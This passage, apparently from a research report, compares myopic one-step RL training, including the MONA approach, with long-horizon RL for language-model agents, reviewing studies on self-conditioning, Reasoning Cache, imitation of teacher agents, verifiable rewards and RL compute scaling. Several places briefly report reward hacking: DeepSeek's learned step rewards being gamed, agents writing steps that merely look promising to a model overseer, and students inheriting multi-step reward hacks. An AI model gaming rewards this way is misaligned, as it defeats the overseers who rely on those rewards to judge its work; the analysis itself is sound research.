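Sinha and colleagues measured the risk within a task directly, using one that required almost no planning or knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models did the first turn almost perfectly. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake, and accuracy on individual turns declined as the task went on.

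The decline might come from the growing context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of wrong ones, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy was below its initial level even when the record was entirely correct, so length did some harm. It fell further as they added more wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters almost overcame the effect of length but still showed self-conditioning.

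Self-conditioning violates the independence assumption and could be a reason to train on long episodes, where a model could learn to ignore its own errors. However, Qwen3 models with thinking mode on did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL may have taught these models to pursue the right answer instead of continuing the pattern in the context. They also suggest that the models may benefit from a fresh start each turn because the software removes their earlier reasoning. Removing the history also helped models without a thinking mode, so it may be possible to reduce self-conditioning partly without training. The study tested finished models and did not control how Qwen had trained them, so it can't establish that RL on short episodes is enough to prevent self-conditioning.

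The differences were much larger when a model had to add many numbers in one reply. DeepSeek-V3 could add only a few when it answered directly, whereas R1, its reasoning version, could add over 100 at an 80% success rate. GPT-5 could add 2,176, which would correspond to a step accuracy of 99.99%. R1 shows that RL on single replies can go along with a large increase in the number of operations a model can chain together. Much of the increase probably comes from writing out the intermediate sums, because models without RL also improved a lot when they did so.

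### When the later work is harder to do

Looking up numbers is an unusually uniform task. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on finding hidden rules by experiment. In one of its three settings, an agent moves around a grid of letters, each of which changes the agent's score or energy in a fixed way, and then reports what the letters do. Luo and colleagues varied the length of the task by using one to five letters. They set no limit on how long the agent, built on the 2025 model GLM-4.5, could explore, and gave 20 points for each correct rule. The last column below converts their percentages back into points.

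| Hidden rules | Percentage of the maximum score | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.4% | 6.9 |
| 2 | 14.1% | 5.6 |
| 3 | 9.37% | 5.6 |
| 4 | 7.03% | 5.6 |
| 5 | 5.62% | 5.6 |

If finding each rule were a separate task with a 34.4% chance of success, an agent facing five rules would still score about 34 points. It scored 5.6. The agent found the equivalent of about 0.34 rules per attempt when there was one to find and 0.28 when there were two or more, so additional rules added work without increasing the number it found.

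Luo and colleagues conclude that length could be the main obstacle. The pattern contradicts independence, but length wasn't the only thing that changed. Some effects in this game can depend on the agent's energy, which other letters may alter, so adding letters can make each rule harder to isolate. An agent that stopped looking after one plausible discovery would also produce this pattern. When Luo and colleagues reviewed failed attempts, they found that agents often stuck to an early assumption. Such an agent needs to learn when to doubt its first idea, and the reward for doing so may come only at the end.

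Giving the agent more steps helped little. Its average score in the grid game peaked at 7.30 with 125 steps and fell to 6.56 with 150. Luo and colleagues report better results when the software cleared the history as it neared the context limit and had the agent continue from its own notes. The improvement required no additional training, which suggests that some failures on long tasks come from how the system manages its context.

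### Reasoning in short rounds

A method from Carnegie Mellon University makes this kind of fresh start part of both training and use. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Cache*, replace one very long chain of thought with a series of short ones:

1. The model reads a problem and reasons for up to 16K tokens, normally ending with an answer.
2. It summarizes this attempt, together with any earlier summary, in one or two paragraphs.
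3. The software discards the full reasoning.
4. The model starts a new attempt from the problem and the summary. The cycle repeats for a chosen number of rounds, and the last answer counts.

One example problem is to find distinct square numbers that together use each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once and have the smallest possible sum. The first round finds 1, 9, 25, 36 and 784, and the summary records this as the only valid set found. The second round begins by checking that result. The model used summaries most often for this kind of checking, although it also tried new approaches in many rounds. Twelve rounds allow 192K tokens of reasoning, but the model never has much more than one round in its context.

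Training runs the cycle three times per problem to produce summaries, then picks two of them. From each, the model writes eight new attempts, and each attempt earns a reward if its own answer is correct. GRPO compares the eight attempts that started from the same summary. Wu and colleagues state that a round gets no credit for what later rounds achieve, and call their rewards myopic. If a step is one round, the optimization horizon is one step. The rewards don't apply to writing summaries.

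The model still practices the later stages of long problems, because the software stores its summaries and uses them as starting points when the model next trains on the same problem. Each pass through the data can add three more rounds to the history behind a summary, though no new attempt is longer than 16K tokens. On the 2025 AIME, the second stage of training added 9.4 points at a 192K budget with stored summaries and about 4 points without them. Short rollouts can therefore provide practice in late situations, which is one of the advantages of long episodes.

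Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and tested it on the November 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) and on FrontierScience, a set of olympiad-level science problems. In the rows marked "rounds", the model could use up to 192K tokens for HMMT and 256K for FrontierScience.

| Training | How the model answers | HMMT | FrontierScience |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | One reply | 39.8% | 23.3% |
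| Ordinary RL, replies up to 32K | One reply | 48.3% | 21.5% |
| None beyond the starting model | Rounds | 56.7% | 29.5% |
| Ordinary RL, replies up to 32K | Rounds | 60.2% | 33.5% |
| Reasoning Cache | Rounds | 66.3% | 34.1% |

With about 500K tokens, the last model scored close to 70% on HMMT. Qwen's own 4-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 62.5% with single replies of up to 81K tokens, but it did better on the 2025 AIME, scoring 81.3% to the last model's 74.9%.

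Training accounts for only part of the improvement from 40% to nearly 70%. At 192K tokens, letting the untrained model work in rounds added 16.9 of the 26.5 points, and training added the other 9.6. The specially trained model beat a model that had ordinary RL and then worked in rounds by 6.1 points on HMMT, but by only 0.6 on FrontierScience.

None of these models was trained to make early rounds useful to later ones, so the table cannot show how much myopic training reduces performance. Even ordinary RL on a single reply is one-step training by Farquhar and colleagues' definition. The results do show that a model can make good use of over ten times its training length without credit passing between rounds. Ordinary RL on single replies of 192K tokens would need about 60 times as much attention computation per training step as Wu and colleagues' method, according to their formulas, because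 attention computation grows with the square of the length.

### Credit for a good summary

Cursor, by contrast, gave summaries credit for the final result when it trained Composer. Wu and colleagues tried a limited version of this in preliminary experiments. They rewarded each summary according to the share of next-round attempts that reached the right answer from it. A model trained only on these rewards was no better than the starting model. Training on both these and the usual rewards improved the model, but by less than training on the usual rewards alone.

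Wu and colleagues blame noisy credit. An excellent summary of a very hard problem earns no reward if every attempt in the next round fails. Composer's method has the same weakness, yet Cassano and Rush reported that trained summaries caused half as much error as prompted ones. Both results may be right. A general model can probably already write a good paragraph about a math solution, whereas a coding agent has to learn which file names and failed commands it will need later. Cursor also trained the summaries together with the work that used them, on a much larger scale. Wu and colleagues extended credit only to the summaries, and only by one round, so they did not test whether reasoning improves when it is rewarded for a later round's success.

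Wu and colleagues' method should fall short when a useful round earns no immediate reward. Suppose the best plan for a hard problem is to spend one round ruling out three approaches and to solve it in the next. The first round earns zero, the same as a round of nonsense, so training doesn't favor it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that a non-myopic version might do significantly better on harder problems. They justify ignoring later rewards by arguing that each round usually makes some progress, in which case aiming for a correct answer now also prepares for the next round.

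This assumption fits mathematics better than many kinds of work. A proof or calculation often moves from one result to the next, and a short summary can keep the results and drop the working. Wu and colleagues expect less benefit for problems that require a search through many possibilities, since the summary would have to list everything the model had already tried. They don't discuss another difference between tasks, which is how much an early mistake affects later rounds. In math, a poor first round wastes little more than time, because the next round can start over. If a coding agent chooses a bad structure for a program, that structure stays in the files, and every later round has to work around it or spend effort replacing it. Because early decisions have larger delayed effects in coding, training that ignores those effects could hurt performance more.

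The method also assigns credit over longer spans than "myopic" suggests. Within a round, the first token gets credit for an answer up to 16K tokens later. An agent could issue dozens of commands in that many tokens, and crediting all of them with the result at the end of the round would be ordinary multi-step RL on a short episode.

Finally, only the last stage of the model's training is known to be short-horizon, so the starting model may have benefited from longer-horizon training. Qwen has not published the length of its training rollouts. Wu and colleagues estimate it at about 16K tokens, because over 99% of the model's replies to HMMT problems end within that length. The estimate is reasonable for math replies, but it doesn't show whether the model also had RL on long agent tasks or learned from the output of another model that had.

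### From answers to proofs

*QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) applied Reasoning Cache to olympiad proofs, which have no final answer for a program to check, so another model graded each proof from 0 to 7 against a list of required steps and common mistakes. The trained model again had 4 billion parameters, but a separate, frozen model wrote the summaries during training, so the trained model could not learn to write better ones.

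A model trained with ordinary RL and one trained with Reasoning Cache scored similarly in their first round. When both continued for more rounds, the Reasoning Cache model did better every time, and its lead was largest over the first three rounds, which was the number used in training. This supports the idea that the training taught the model to build on summaries. As in the earlier work, neither version of the training rewarded a round for later success.

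*QED-Nano* is a useful extension to another kind of problem, but it isn't an independent replication, because all four people who wrote *Reasoning Cache* also worked on it. Its training also wasn't purely short-horizon. Before RL, the final model was trained to imitate about 7,500 proofs by DeepSeek-Math-V2, a model with 685 billion parameters, and the ordinary RL stage allowed replies of up to 50,000 tokens.

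### Copying long attempts

A developer can also train on long attempts without any reward by having a student model imitate a stronger teacher, as in KLong's training before RL. The student then becomes more likely to take an early action because the teacher took it, regardless of what happened later. Two studies from October 2026 used this method for command-line agents.

Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) built 1,535 tasks designed to take many steps for *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*. Their software rebuilt any task in which a test agent could skip part of the intended work, for example because a supplied file already contained the function it was meant to write. They collected 2,852 attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, averaging 52.8 turns each, and trained Qwen3.5-27B to imitate them. Qwen's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 41.6% to 55.8%. Another group had reached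 52.8% from the same starting model with 32,000 attempts. The smaller dataset may have produced a higher score because its attempts were longer, but also because its tasks or teacher model were better.

Choosing which attempts a model learns to copy can reintroduce outcome rewards. If a developer keeps only the successes, training makes every action in them more likely because of the final result, much as Shen and colleagues' RL algorithm does. Zou and colleagues seem to have done little filtering by success. They kept about 93% of the attempts they collected, although the teacher passed only half of the tasks in a sample of 100, so most of its failures must have stayed in the training data.

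In a case that Zou and colleagues selected, the original and trained models each had 12 hours to improve a program that combines several views of a scene into a 3D model. The original stopped after 12 minutes, having judged its score good enough on a measure it had designed. The trained model kept experimenting, found that its measure missed gaps in coverage, and finished with a hidden score 27% higher. Imitation can apparently teach an agent to keep working and to check its early results, which the agents in *UltraHorizon* often failed to do.

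In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained a student model, Qwen3-8B, on the same set of completed attempts, cut off after 4K, 8K, 12K or 16K tokens. Each of the four trained agents then tried every task in Terminal-Bench 1.0 eight times.

| Tokens kept from each attempt | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Training time |
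|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 78 | 24 | 10 hours |
| 8K | 97 | 25 | 22 hours |
| 12K | 111 | 29 | 35 hours |
| 16K | 110 | 26 | 51 hours |

Training on the first 12K tokens of each teacher run instead of the first 4K produced 42% more successes. None of the versions used a reward. The longer cutoff gave the student more data, but it also included the later stages, where the teacher checks its work and recovers from failed commands. Agents trained on 4K tokens tended to stop too early. Those trained on 16K solved no more tasks than the 12K agents and took more steps even when they succeeded. Dang and colleagues raised successes at 16K from 110 to 126 by training on the short beginnings first, then adding only the continuations to which the student already assigned fairly high probability.

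In 82 of the 111 successes at 12K, the agent repaired something that had gone wrong. The compounding formula leaves out such repairs, which can matter as much as accuracy. If a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps but fixes 80% of its mistakes, only 0.2% of steps leave an unfixed mistake, and the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success rises from 69 steps to about 346. A developer could train a model to make many of these repairs with short episodes that begin just after an error.

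Training a student to imitate a teacher does not show how the teacher acquired its abilities. If DeepSeek's models learned to persist and recover through RL on long tasks, the students inherited some of the benefits of long-horizon optimization without undergoing it. They could also inherit any multi-step reward hacks that appear in the attempts they copy. A developer who trains a student this way to avoid long-horizon RL still depends on someone else having done it.

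## Verifiable rewards and compute as rival explanations

As developers lengthened their training rollouts, they also moved from rewards based on people's impressions to rewards that a program can check, and they used far more compute for RL. The gains since 2024 are evidence against myopic training only to the extent that these two changes don't account for them.

### Why checkable rewards favor long horizons

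A test or a known answer can usually check only finished work. A program can compare the last line of a math solution with the correct number, but it has nothing to compare the third line with, because there are many good ways to begin. Tests of an online shop's checkout all fail until most of the checkout exists. A reward that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment therefore comes at the end of the attempt, and the easiest way to use it is to apply it to every earlier step.

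R1-Zero, which learned only from such checks, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME during training, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek avoided using neural reward models to score outcomes or steps in reasoning tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale RL. For the same reason, it limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in R1's second RL stage.

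The main advantage of a checkable reward may therefore be that a developer can train against it for a long time before the score stops reflecting the quality of the work. If a learned reward becomes useless after a few hundred updates and a test stays useful for ten thousand, training with the test will probably produce the better model at any horizon. In the history of these models, that advantage would look like a benefit of long-horizon training. But a developer can run tests after every action, so checkable rewards don't require a long horizon.

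### New abilities or more frequent successes

One argument for long horizons is that they let a model discover strategies it would not otherwise find. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether RL with verifiable rewards had led to such discoveries. They compared models before and after RL using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that gets a problem right 1% of the time has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

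The RL-trained models did better on the first attempt, but the original models overtook them on every math benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, first-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Results were similar on programming and visual reasoning tasks.

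Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Passing a full set of unit tests by guessing is nearly impossible, and for math, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The original model solved 25 such problems on GSM8K, and for 24 it wrote at least one valid chain of reasoning. By contrast, a model trained to imitate R1 outperformed the original at every number of attempts, which suggests that it learned methods the original lacked.

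For single replies, then, the usual RL of early 2025 mainly raised the frequency of solutions that models could already produce. This weakens the argument from discovery, but on long tasks a change in frequency can amount to a new ability. A model with 90% accuracy per step has less than a 1% chance of completing a 100-step task even once in 256 attempts. At 99% accuracy per step, more than a third of attempts succeed. A developer could get this improvement without teaching the model any new steps.

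Yue and colleagues did not test multi-turn agents, and suggest that interaction with an environment, or much more training, might produce new abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limit Yue and colleagues found to problems that the model never solves, which give RL no success to reinforce, and claims that a curriculum can move the limit. This fits Motwani and colleagues' results on long chains of math problems. If the claim is right, the important factor is access to problems of the right difficulty, which a myopic method would also need.

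### Gains from random rewards

According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the study *Spurious Rewards* found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Random rewards contain no information about whether an answer is right, so neither a reliable check nor credit from a distant result can explain the 21.4-point gain.

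One proposed cause is clipping, which limits how far a single update can move a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% of the token's current probability, up or down. A token at 90% then has an upper limit of 108%, which it can never reach, so only the lower limit of 72% restrains it. A token at 10% is restrained in both directions, at 8% and 12%. Over many random updates, this asymmetry can make common tokens slightly more common. Qwen2.5-Math often solves math problems by writing code, and if this habit works well, strengthening it raises the score.

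Another explanation is contamination. Given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.60% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 3.80%, which suggests that Qwen had seen many of the problems before. Random rewards helped Llama and OLMo2 little or made them worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on the newer AIME 2025. But some researchers report gains on models outside the Qwen family, and argue that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a useful signal. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy.

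*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 on strings of random tokens, with random rewards. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a math problem. The paper's explanation is that a prompt can bring out useful behavior the model already has, which some of the random updates then reinforce. It reports the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the effect is probably not entirely peculiar to Qwen's math models.

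These results are a reason to discount gains on older math benchmarks when judging any RL method. One such gain is the five-point rise on MATH-500 that Motwani and colleagues reported for their curriculum. Their comparison with ordinary RL on the same model is more informative. The random-reward results matter less for long agent tasks. Zhang and colleagues' 7B model solved 2% of AppWorld's tasks before RL and 39% afterward, so it probably learned something from the rewards.

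### DeepSeek's trial of step-level rewards

DeepSeek made the best-known attempt by a major developer to score individual reasoning steps, using networks called process reward models. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it gave up on them early in the development of R1, after finding it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. It also concluded that a learned step reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs repeated retraining.

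This is some evidence against training on step-level scores, and it comes from people who had good reason to make the method work, but it is weaker evidence against MONA.

DeepSeek had difficulty defining steps because it treated parts of one chain of thought as separate steps. MONA avoids this by treating the entire reply, or each of an agent's commands, as one step. Approval also differs from correctness. A model that checks a hard proof for errors gives poor guidance about which lines to write, because a correct line may lead nowhere and an incorrect guess may reveal the right approach. MONA's overseer could approve of such a guess because it is useful.

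The objection about reward hacking applies to any learned judge. DeepSeek also avoided neural models that score whole answers, so its experience doesn't show that feedback on steps is worse than feedback on outcomes. The trial may not have been myopic either, since the step-level variant in *DeepSeekMath* also credits each token with the scores of later steps.

A fair test would use a strong overseer that can reason at length about each action, and would keep later scores from reinforcing earlier steps. But DeepSeek's experience shows that if the overseer is a model, the agent may learn to write steps that merely look promising. The developer would have to notice and correct this without using final outcomes to train the overseer.

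### Checkable tasks that improved slowly

If checkable rewards caused most of the gains, models should have improved most where checking is easy. This is roughly what happened with early reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared reasoning models with their closest non-reasoning counterparts and found large gains on competition math, but almost none on a creative-writing benchmark or on guessing where a photo was taken. Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks. But they also did well on AidanBench, which tests creative answers to open-ended questions.

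In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, points out a larger exception. Agents that operate a computer have improved much more slowly than coding agents, even though it is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item from Etsy or submitted a tax return. He argues that a task also has to be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel from an identical starting point. A developer can give a thousand agents copies of the same software repository, but can't have them repeatedly test the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon will detect and block them.

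This matters because GRPO compares attempts at the same task. If the shop runs out of stock between two attempts, the difference in their scores may have nothing to do with what the agents did. Developers can build copies of popular websites, but Patel says this currently takes a lot of labor. He also grants that the slow progress has other causes, such as less training data with images and how much context video takes up.

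Patel's comparison shows that verifiability alone isn't enough, but it doesn't support the long-horizon explanation any better. Web agents can also get credit over a whole multi-step episode, yet they still fell behind coding agents. Checking a web task is sometimes harder than it sounds, which weakens the comparison. The model that graded attempts for Shen and colleagues disagreed with WebArena's own checks about 11% of the time.

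Myopic training may have an advantage on tasks that developers can't repeat. An overseer can compare ten proposed next actions without carrying out any of them, whereas comparing ten final outcomes requires ten separate attempts. Patel gives the examples of starting a business and winning an election, which nobody can attempt even twice under the same conditions. Developers thus adopted long-horizon training mainly in the areas most favorable to it, so their success there is weak evidence about what would work best elsewhere.

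Patel also suggests that practice on short tasks may not prepare a model for long ones. He quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a model trained with a short context may do worse when used with a longer one, though Patel concedes that he may be reading too much into the remark. Amodei's remark is about context length in training, which a developer could increase while still crediting each action only for its immediate reward.

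### Long rollouts with judged rewards

Long rollouts whose reward depends on judgment can also help separate the effect of verifiable rewards from that of a long horizon. Two of the systems described earlier are examples. OpenAI used a model to grade some of deep research's answers against rubrics. KLong's score on PaperBench rose by 6.7 points during RL, in which a judge model graded the code.

Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) moves further from checkable tasks, describing RL on synthetic assignments in finance, law, consulting and operations. The company started from GLM-5.3 Flash, an open model, and reports an average gain of 4.1 points across six knowledge-work benchmarks, with 6.5% fewer tokens. It also says that on its internal tests the model scores within three points of Claude Opus 5.5 and costs $0.13 per task, compared with $6.96 for Opus.

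The reward comes from a rubric of yes-or-no criteria that a judge applies to the finished document. In one assignment, the agent has to tell a company's board what it can approve now and what lawyers must clear first. The rubric's criterion states the substance of a good answer, so the judge has to check for particular facts instead of forming a general impression. The judge would reject good answers with different wording if the criterion required the exact phrase "sole forecast basis", and would accept answers that leave out the lawyers if it required only a useful update.

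If the results hold up, long-horizon RL can work without unit tests. But the results come from the company that sells the model, partly from its own benchmark, and a four-point gain on an already capable model is modest. Detailed rubrics also make judged work more like checkable work. The company considered training on records of real users' tasks, but decided against it because it would have had to guess at unstated preferences and rebuild each user's environment exactly to repeat the task. Patel describes the second problem.

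These systems show only that full-episode credit works with judged rewards, not how much worse one-step credit would be. None of the developers reports a version in which the same judge scored each action and later scores didn't count toward it. That comparison seems feasible, since a judge that can grade a finished legal memo could probably also assess a plan for writing it.

### The growth in RL compute

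Developers have published few figures for RL compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, cite 100,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. They put the increase in RL compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3 at more than tenfold, and report a similar increase from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4.

Longer rollouts are one way to use this compute. A 700,000-token attempt, the average for the larger model in *QwenGyre*, requires at least 21 times as much generation as a 32,768-token reply from the same model. A fair comparison at equal compute would therefore give the short-rollout arm many more attempts. Few studies do this, although Motwani and colleagues did match the compute of their baselines. Shortening only the optimization horizon is easier to test, because both arms can use rollouts of the same length.

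Epoch AI's article on reasoning models estimates how much the first reasoning training was worth in terms of pre-training compute. The method works as follows:

1. Fit a curve that relates the pre-training compute of OpenAI's earlier models to their scores on a benchmark.
2. Find the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score.
3. Divide this by the compute of the corresponding non-reasoning model.

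For o1 and GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the result is about 9. Across the benchmarks and models that Epoch AI examined, the central estimate is around 10, with a range from 1 to 100. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts, so extra compute can't explain most of the initial jump.

Training seems to account for about half of the gain. Epoch AI estimated this by assuming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training, then testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. Extended thinking used 10 to 20 times as many tokens. If a tenfold gain is split into two equal factors, training and longer thinking at answer time would each multiply performance by about 3.2. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain because they depend on guesses about which model came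 from which and on benchmarks that favor easily checked tasks.

The estimate also doesn't measure the value of assigning credit across many steps. From the available descriptions, o1 seems to have learned from single replies. The first large gain from reasoning training is therefore compatible with one-step horizons. The progress that needs explaining came later, when developers added agent tasks and much more compute.

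### How much a long rollout can teach

Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that long rollouts are a very inefficient way to use compute. He estimates that once pre-training is well underway, a model can learn about 3 bits of information from each token of text. In RL with a pass/fail score, it can learn at most one bit from a whole attempt.

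An attempt provides the maximum of one bit only when the success rate is 50%, because the result is then hardest to predict. At a 10% success rate it provides about 0.47 bits, and at 1% about 0.08. The maximum is 0.0001 bits per token for an attempt of 10,000 tokens, and a millionth of a bit per token for an attempt of a million. Ord considers a million tokens a reasonable guess for tasks that take a person an hour and a half.

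In theory, this argument favors short horizons. If an agent takes 200 actions in a million tokens and an overseer approves or rejects each one, the agent can receive up to 200 bits of feedback per attempt instead of one, though the overseer's work also takes compute. Developers who chose a single final score must have found it more useful than the extra feedback, thought that reliable judgments of single actions would cost too much, or never compared the two.

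Ord warns against drawing strong conclusions from his numbers. They are upper limits, and a model may learn less in either kind of training. Partial scores can convey more than one bit. Some bits are also worth much more than others. Whether a program works matters more than the exact wording of a hasty comment on a web forum, and 200 unreliable approvals might be worth less than one reliable test.

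Ord makes a separate claim about returns to scale in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale*. He uses OpenAI's benchmark results to estimate that RL compute must grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from using 100 times as much compute when the model answers. In the forum version, *How well does RL scale*, he extends this to pre-training. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times the pre-training compute of the one before. Matching the gain from one such step takes about 1,000 times as much compute per answer, and would take about a million times as much RL compute because RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude.

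Low information per token can't fully explain such poor returns. If RL needed 10,000 times as much compute as pre-training at every stage, its performance curve would lie further to the right on a logarithmic scale but be just as steep. The curve becomes flatter only if efficiency keeps falling during training. This could happen if attempts get longer, as R1-Zero's replies did.

If Ord's ratio is right, compute explains less of the progress. A tenfold increase in RL compute, like the one from o1 to o3, would help only about as much as letting the model think three times as long. Much of the progress would have to come from something else, such as better base models, better tasks or longer horizons. But the ratio comes from a few published charts, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) replies that the data on RL scaling is thin. Ord also argues that developers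 could multiply their RL compute so quickly only because they started from very little. A 27-fold increase over R1-Zero's RL compute would equal its pre-training compute.

### Whether longer replies raise the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues measured the effect of length directly. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL experiments, mostly on math with an 8-billion-parameter model, and combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. For each run, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the model's pass rate on problems that they had held out of training:

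R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, and R_0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling the run approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. Reducing C_mid only makes learning faster, whereas raising A lets the model reach scores it otherwise never would.

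| Training run | Ceiling (A) | Midpoint (C_mid) | Steepness (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: replies up to 14K tokens, batch size 768 | 61.0% | 2,542 GPU-hours | 1.92 |
| Replies up to 32K tokens | 64.5% | 11,272 GPU-hours | 1.89 |
| Batch size 2,048 | 64.5% | 10,909 GPU-hours | 1.70 |
| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 71.0% | 4,242 GPU-hours | 1.65 |

With longer replies, the model took 4.4 times as much compute to reach the midpoint, but its estimated ceiling rose by 3.5 points. The error margin, estimated from three repetitions of the standard run, was 2 points, so the ceiling probably did rise, though by an uncertain amount.

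The formula also shows when the longer replies pay off. Suppose the model solves 30% of the problems before RL. The fitted curves then predict these pass rates:

| GPU-hours | Replies up to 14K | Replies up to 32K |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 54% | 36% |
| 20,000 | 60% | 56% |
| 50,000 | 61% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 61% | 64% |

The curves cross at about 35,000 GPU-hours. A researcher who stopped at 20,000 would conclude that long replies do harm. The small experiments in which long action limits did badly, such as the fixed limit of 30 actions for web agents, may also have stopped too early. Compute and length therefore aren't fully separate explanations, because growth in RL compute may have made longer rollouts worthwhile.

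Changes other than longer replies also raised the ceiling. A larger batch had almost exactly the same effect, even though it changed neither the reply length nor the way credit reached earlier tokens. In an earlier version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, more than twice the gain from longer replies. A larger model raised it by ten points. A developer who made several of these changes at once could easily attribute too much of the gain to longer rollouts.

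Khatri and colleagues also found that training often became unstable when 10% to 15% of replies hit the length limit. Longer limits let more replies finish, which may explain some of their benefit. The same could be true of R1-Zero. DeepSeek reports that the model's accuracy and reply length both jumped when the limit doubled, but it did not continue a second run under the old limit for comparison.

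Estimates of a ceiling also depend on which curve researchers fit. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with one that rises steadily with the logarithm of compute and has no ceiling. Both fit the early data very well, since a plateau usually appears only late in training. Their predictions were reliable in math up to about twice the compute used for the fit, but less reliable in coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues extended their runs to check their forecasts, which makes their result more credible than a fit alone.

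Even so, ScaleRL tests only episode length. The optimization horizon stayed at one step, since each attempt was a single reply. Khatri and colleagues list multi-turn RL and denser rewards as future work. Nobody appears to have compared all four combinations of horizon and reward on the same tasks with the same compute, and the closest comparisons cover only some of the combinations.

| Optimization horizon | Reward | Examples | What researchers have compared |
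|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Checkable | R1's math training; Reasoning Cache | Reply lengths in ScaleRL and task lengths in H1, at known or equal compute; one-step against longer credit only in the small poker experiment |
| One step | Judged | RLHF on chat replies; QED-Nano's proofs | One-step approval against full credit in MONA's small environments; no comparison on long agent tasks |
| Many steps | Checkable | QwenGyre; agents trained on AppWorld | Different step limits, where longer limits also used more compute; no one-step version |
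| Many steps | Judged | KLong; Ultramarine 1 Flash | Models before and after RL; no one-step version with the same judge |

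## What the choices of competing labs can reveal

Economists often infer what people want from what they buy. Paul Samuelson proposed this approach, now called revealed preference, in 1938. If a shopper buys tea for $3 when the shop also sells coffee for $2, the shopper presumably prefers the tea at those prices. The inference fails if the shop had run out of coffee or the shopper never noticed it.

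Developers' choice of long-horizon training is evidence that it works better only if they could have trained the same agent with one-step credit and had some idea how well that agent would do. Both conditions probably hold for the crudest myopic training, since it is clear without an experiment that it fails when the only reward comes at the end. It is much less clear that they hold for one-step training with good approval feedback, which requires an overseer that can judge thousands of intermediate actions. No published comparison shows how well this method works on long agent tasks. In a reply under the post by Farquhar and colleagues, Shah says that no AGI lab pursues even its capability goals with full competence, which is a reason to doubt that labs compared every method they could have.

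Developers used one-step training in RLHF before they moved to long-horizon training, but the switch doesn't show which method is better for the same job, because their options had changed. In 2022, giving credit across hundreds of steps was hardly practical, since models failed long tasks too often to earn any reward. By 2026, developers wanted agents that could finish those tasks, and they could not train them with ratings of single chat replies.

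### How firms can copy a mistake

Even if every firm has some evidence of its own, agreement among them may add little. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's 1992 paper on fads and fashion explains why with a model in which firms decide one after another, and each sees the earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. An information cascade begins when those choices outweigh any result a firm could get alone.

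Suppose long-horizon training has a 50% chance of being better, and each firm runs a private test that is right 70% of the time. A firm whose evidence is evenly balanced follows its own test.

1. The first firm's test favors long horizons. The firm is now 70% confident and adopts them.
2. The second firm infers the first firm's result from its choice. Its own test also favors long horizons, which makes it 84% confident, so it adopts them too. An unfavorable test would have canceled the first firm's result, and the second firm would have stayed out.
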